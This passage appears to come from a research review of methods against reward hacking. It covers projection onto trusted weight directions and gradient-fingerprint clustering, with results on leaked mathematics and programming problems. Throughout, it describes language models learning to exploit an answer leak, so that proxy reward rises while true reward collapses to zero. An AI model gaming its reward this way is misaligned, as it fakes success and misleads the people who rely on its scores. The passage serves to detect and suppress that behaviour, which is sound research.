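| Optimizer | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
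|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The unrestricted model learned to exploit the leak within about 50 steps. Two existing methods that smooth training only delayed the collapse, and the models trained with them also had zero true reward after two passes. Projection preserved the true reward without lowering its peak, so it didn't work just by stopping the model from learning. But exploiting the leak still earned a higher proxy reward, and Deng and colleagues describe their method as delaying reward hacking. With five or ten trusted directions, the model avoided the leak for about 200 steps, and with one direction it still wasn't fully exploiting the leak after 400.

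They also tracked the dominant direction of the weight changes during training. In a run without leaks, the cosine between this direction at step 20 and at step 80 averaged about 0.8. In a run that learned to exploit the leak, it was about 0.2 lower on average and below 0.1 in some layers. These cosines compare two stages of the same run, so they don't show how close either direction was to the goal's gradient.

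The trusted directions also lie in the space of the model's weights, not the space of its answers. A small movement along one of them can change many kinds of answer, and some of those changes may be bad. The information about the goal comes from the clean examples. If the goal requires a skill that those examples don't teach, the projection may block the steps that would improve that skill. So far the evidence comes from one model and one kind of loophole.

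In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use weight gradients to choose training examples instead. For each answer, they compute the change in a small set of added weights that would make the answer more likely, compress it and scale it to length one. They group these "fingerprints" into two clusters by distance. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, so this is equivalent to grouping them by angle. These angles are between the gradients of different answers, not between a proxy's gradient and a goal's.

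The clusters alone don't show which answers are honest, so the method also requires inspecting 16 answers from each cluster, which the researchers had strong language models do. They tested the method on the same kind of leaked mathematics problems. They stopped reinforcement learning early and continued training on answers that the fingerprints marked as honest. True accuracy was 37.1 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for uninterrupted reinforcement learning and 48.4 percent for training without leaks.

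Much of that gain came from stopping early. Accuracy was already 30.5 percent at that point, and further training on randomly chosen correct answers raised it to 32.0 percent, so selecting answers by fingerprint added about five points. On programming problems, it added about seven points, bringing true accuracy to 23.3 percent. The method became less reliable once more than 90 percent of the answers exploited the leak, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.
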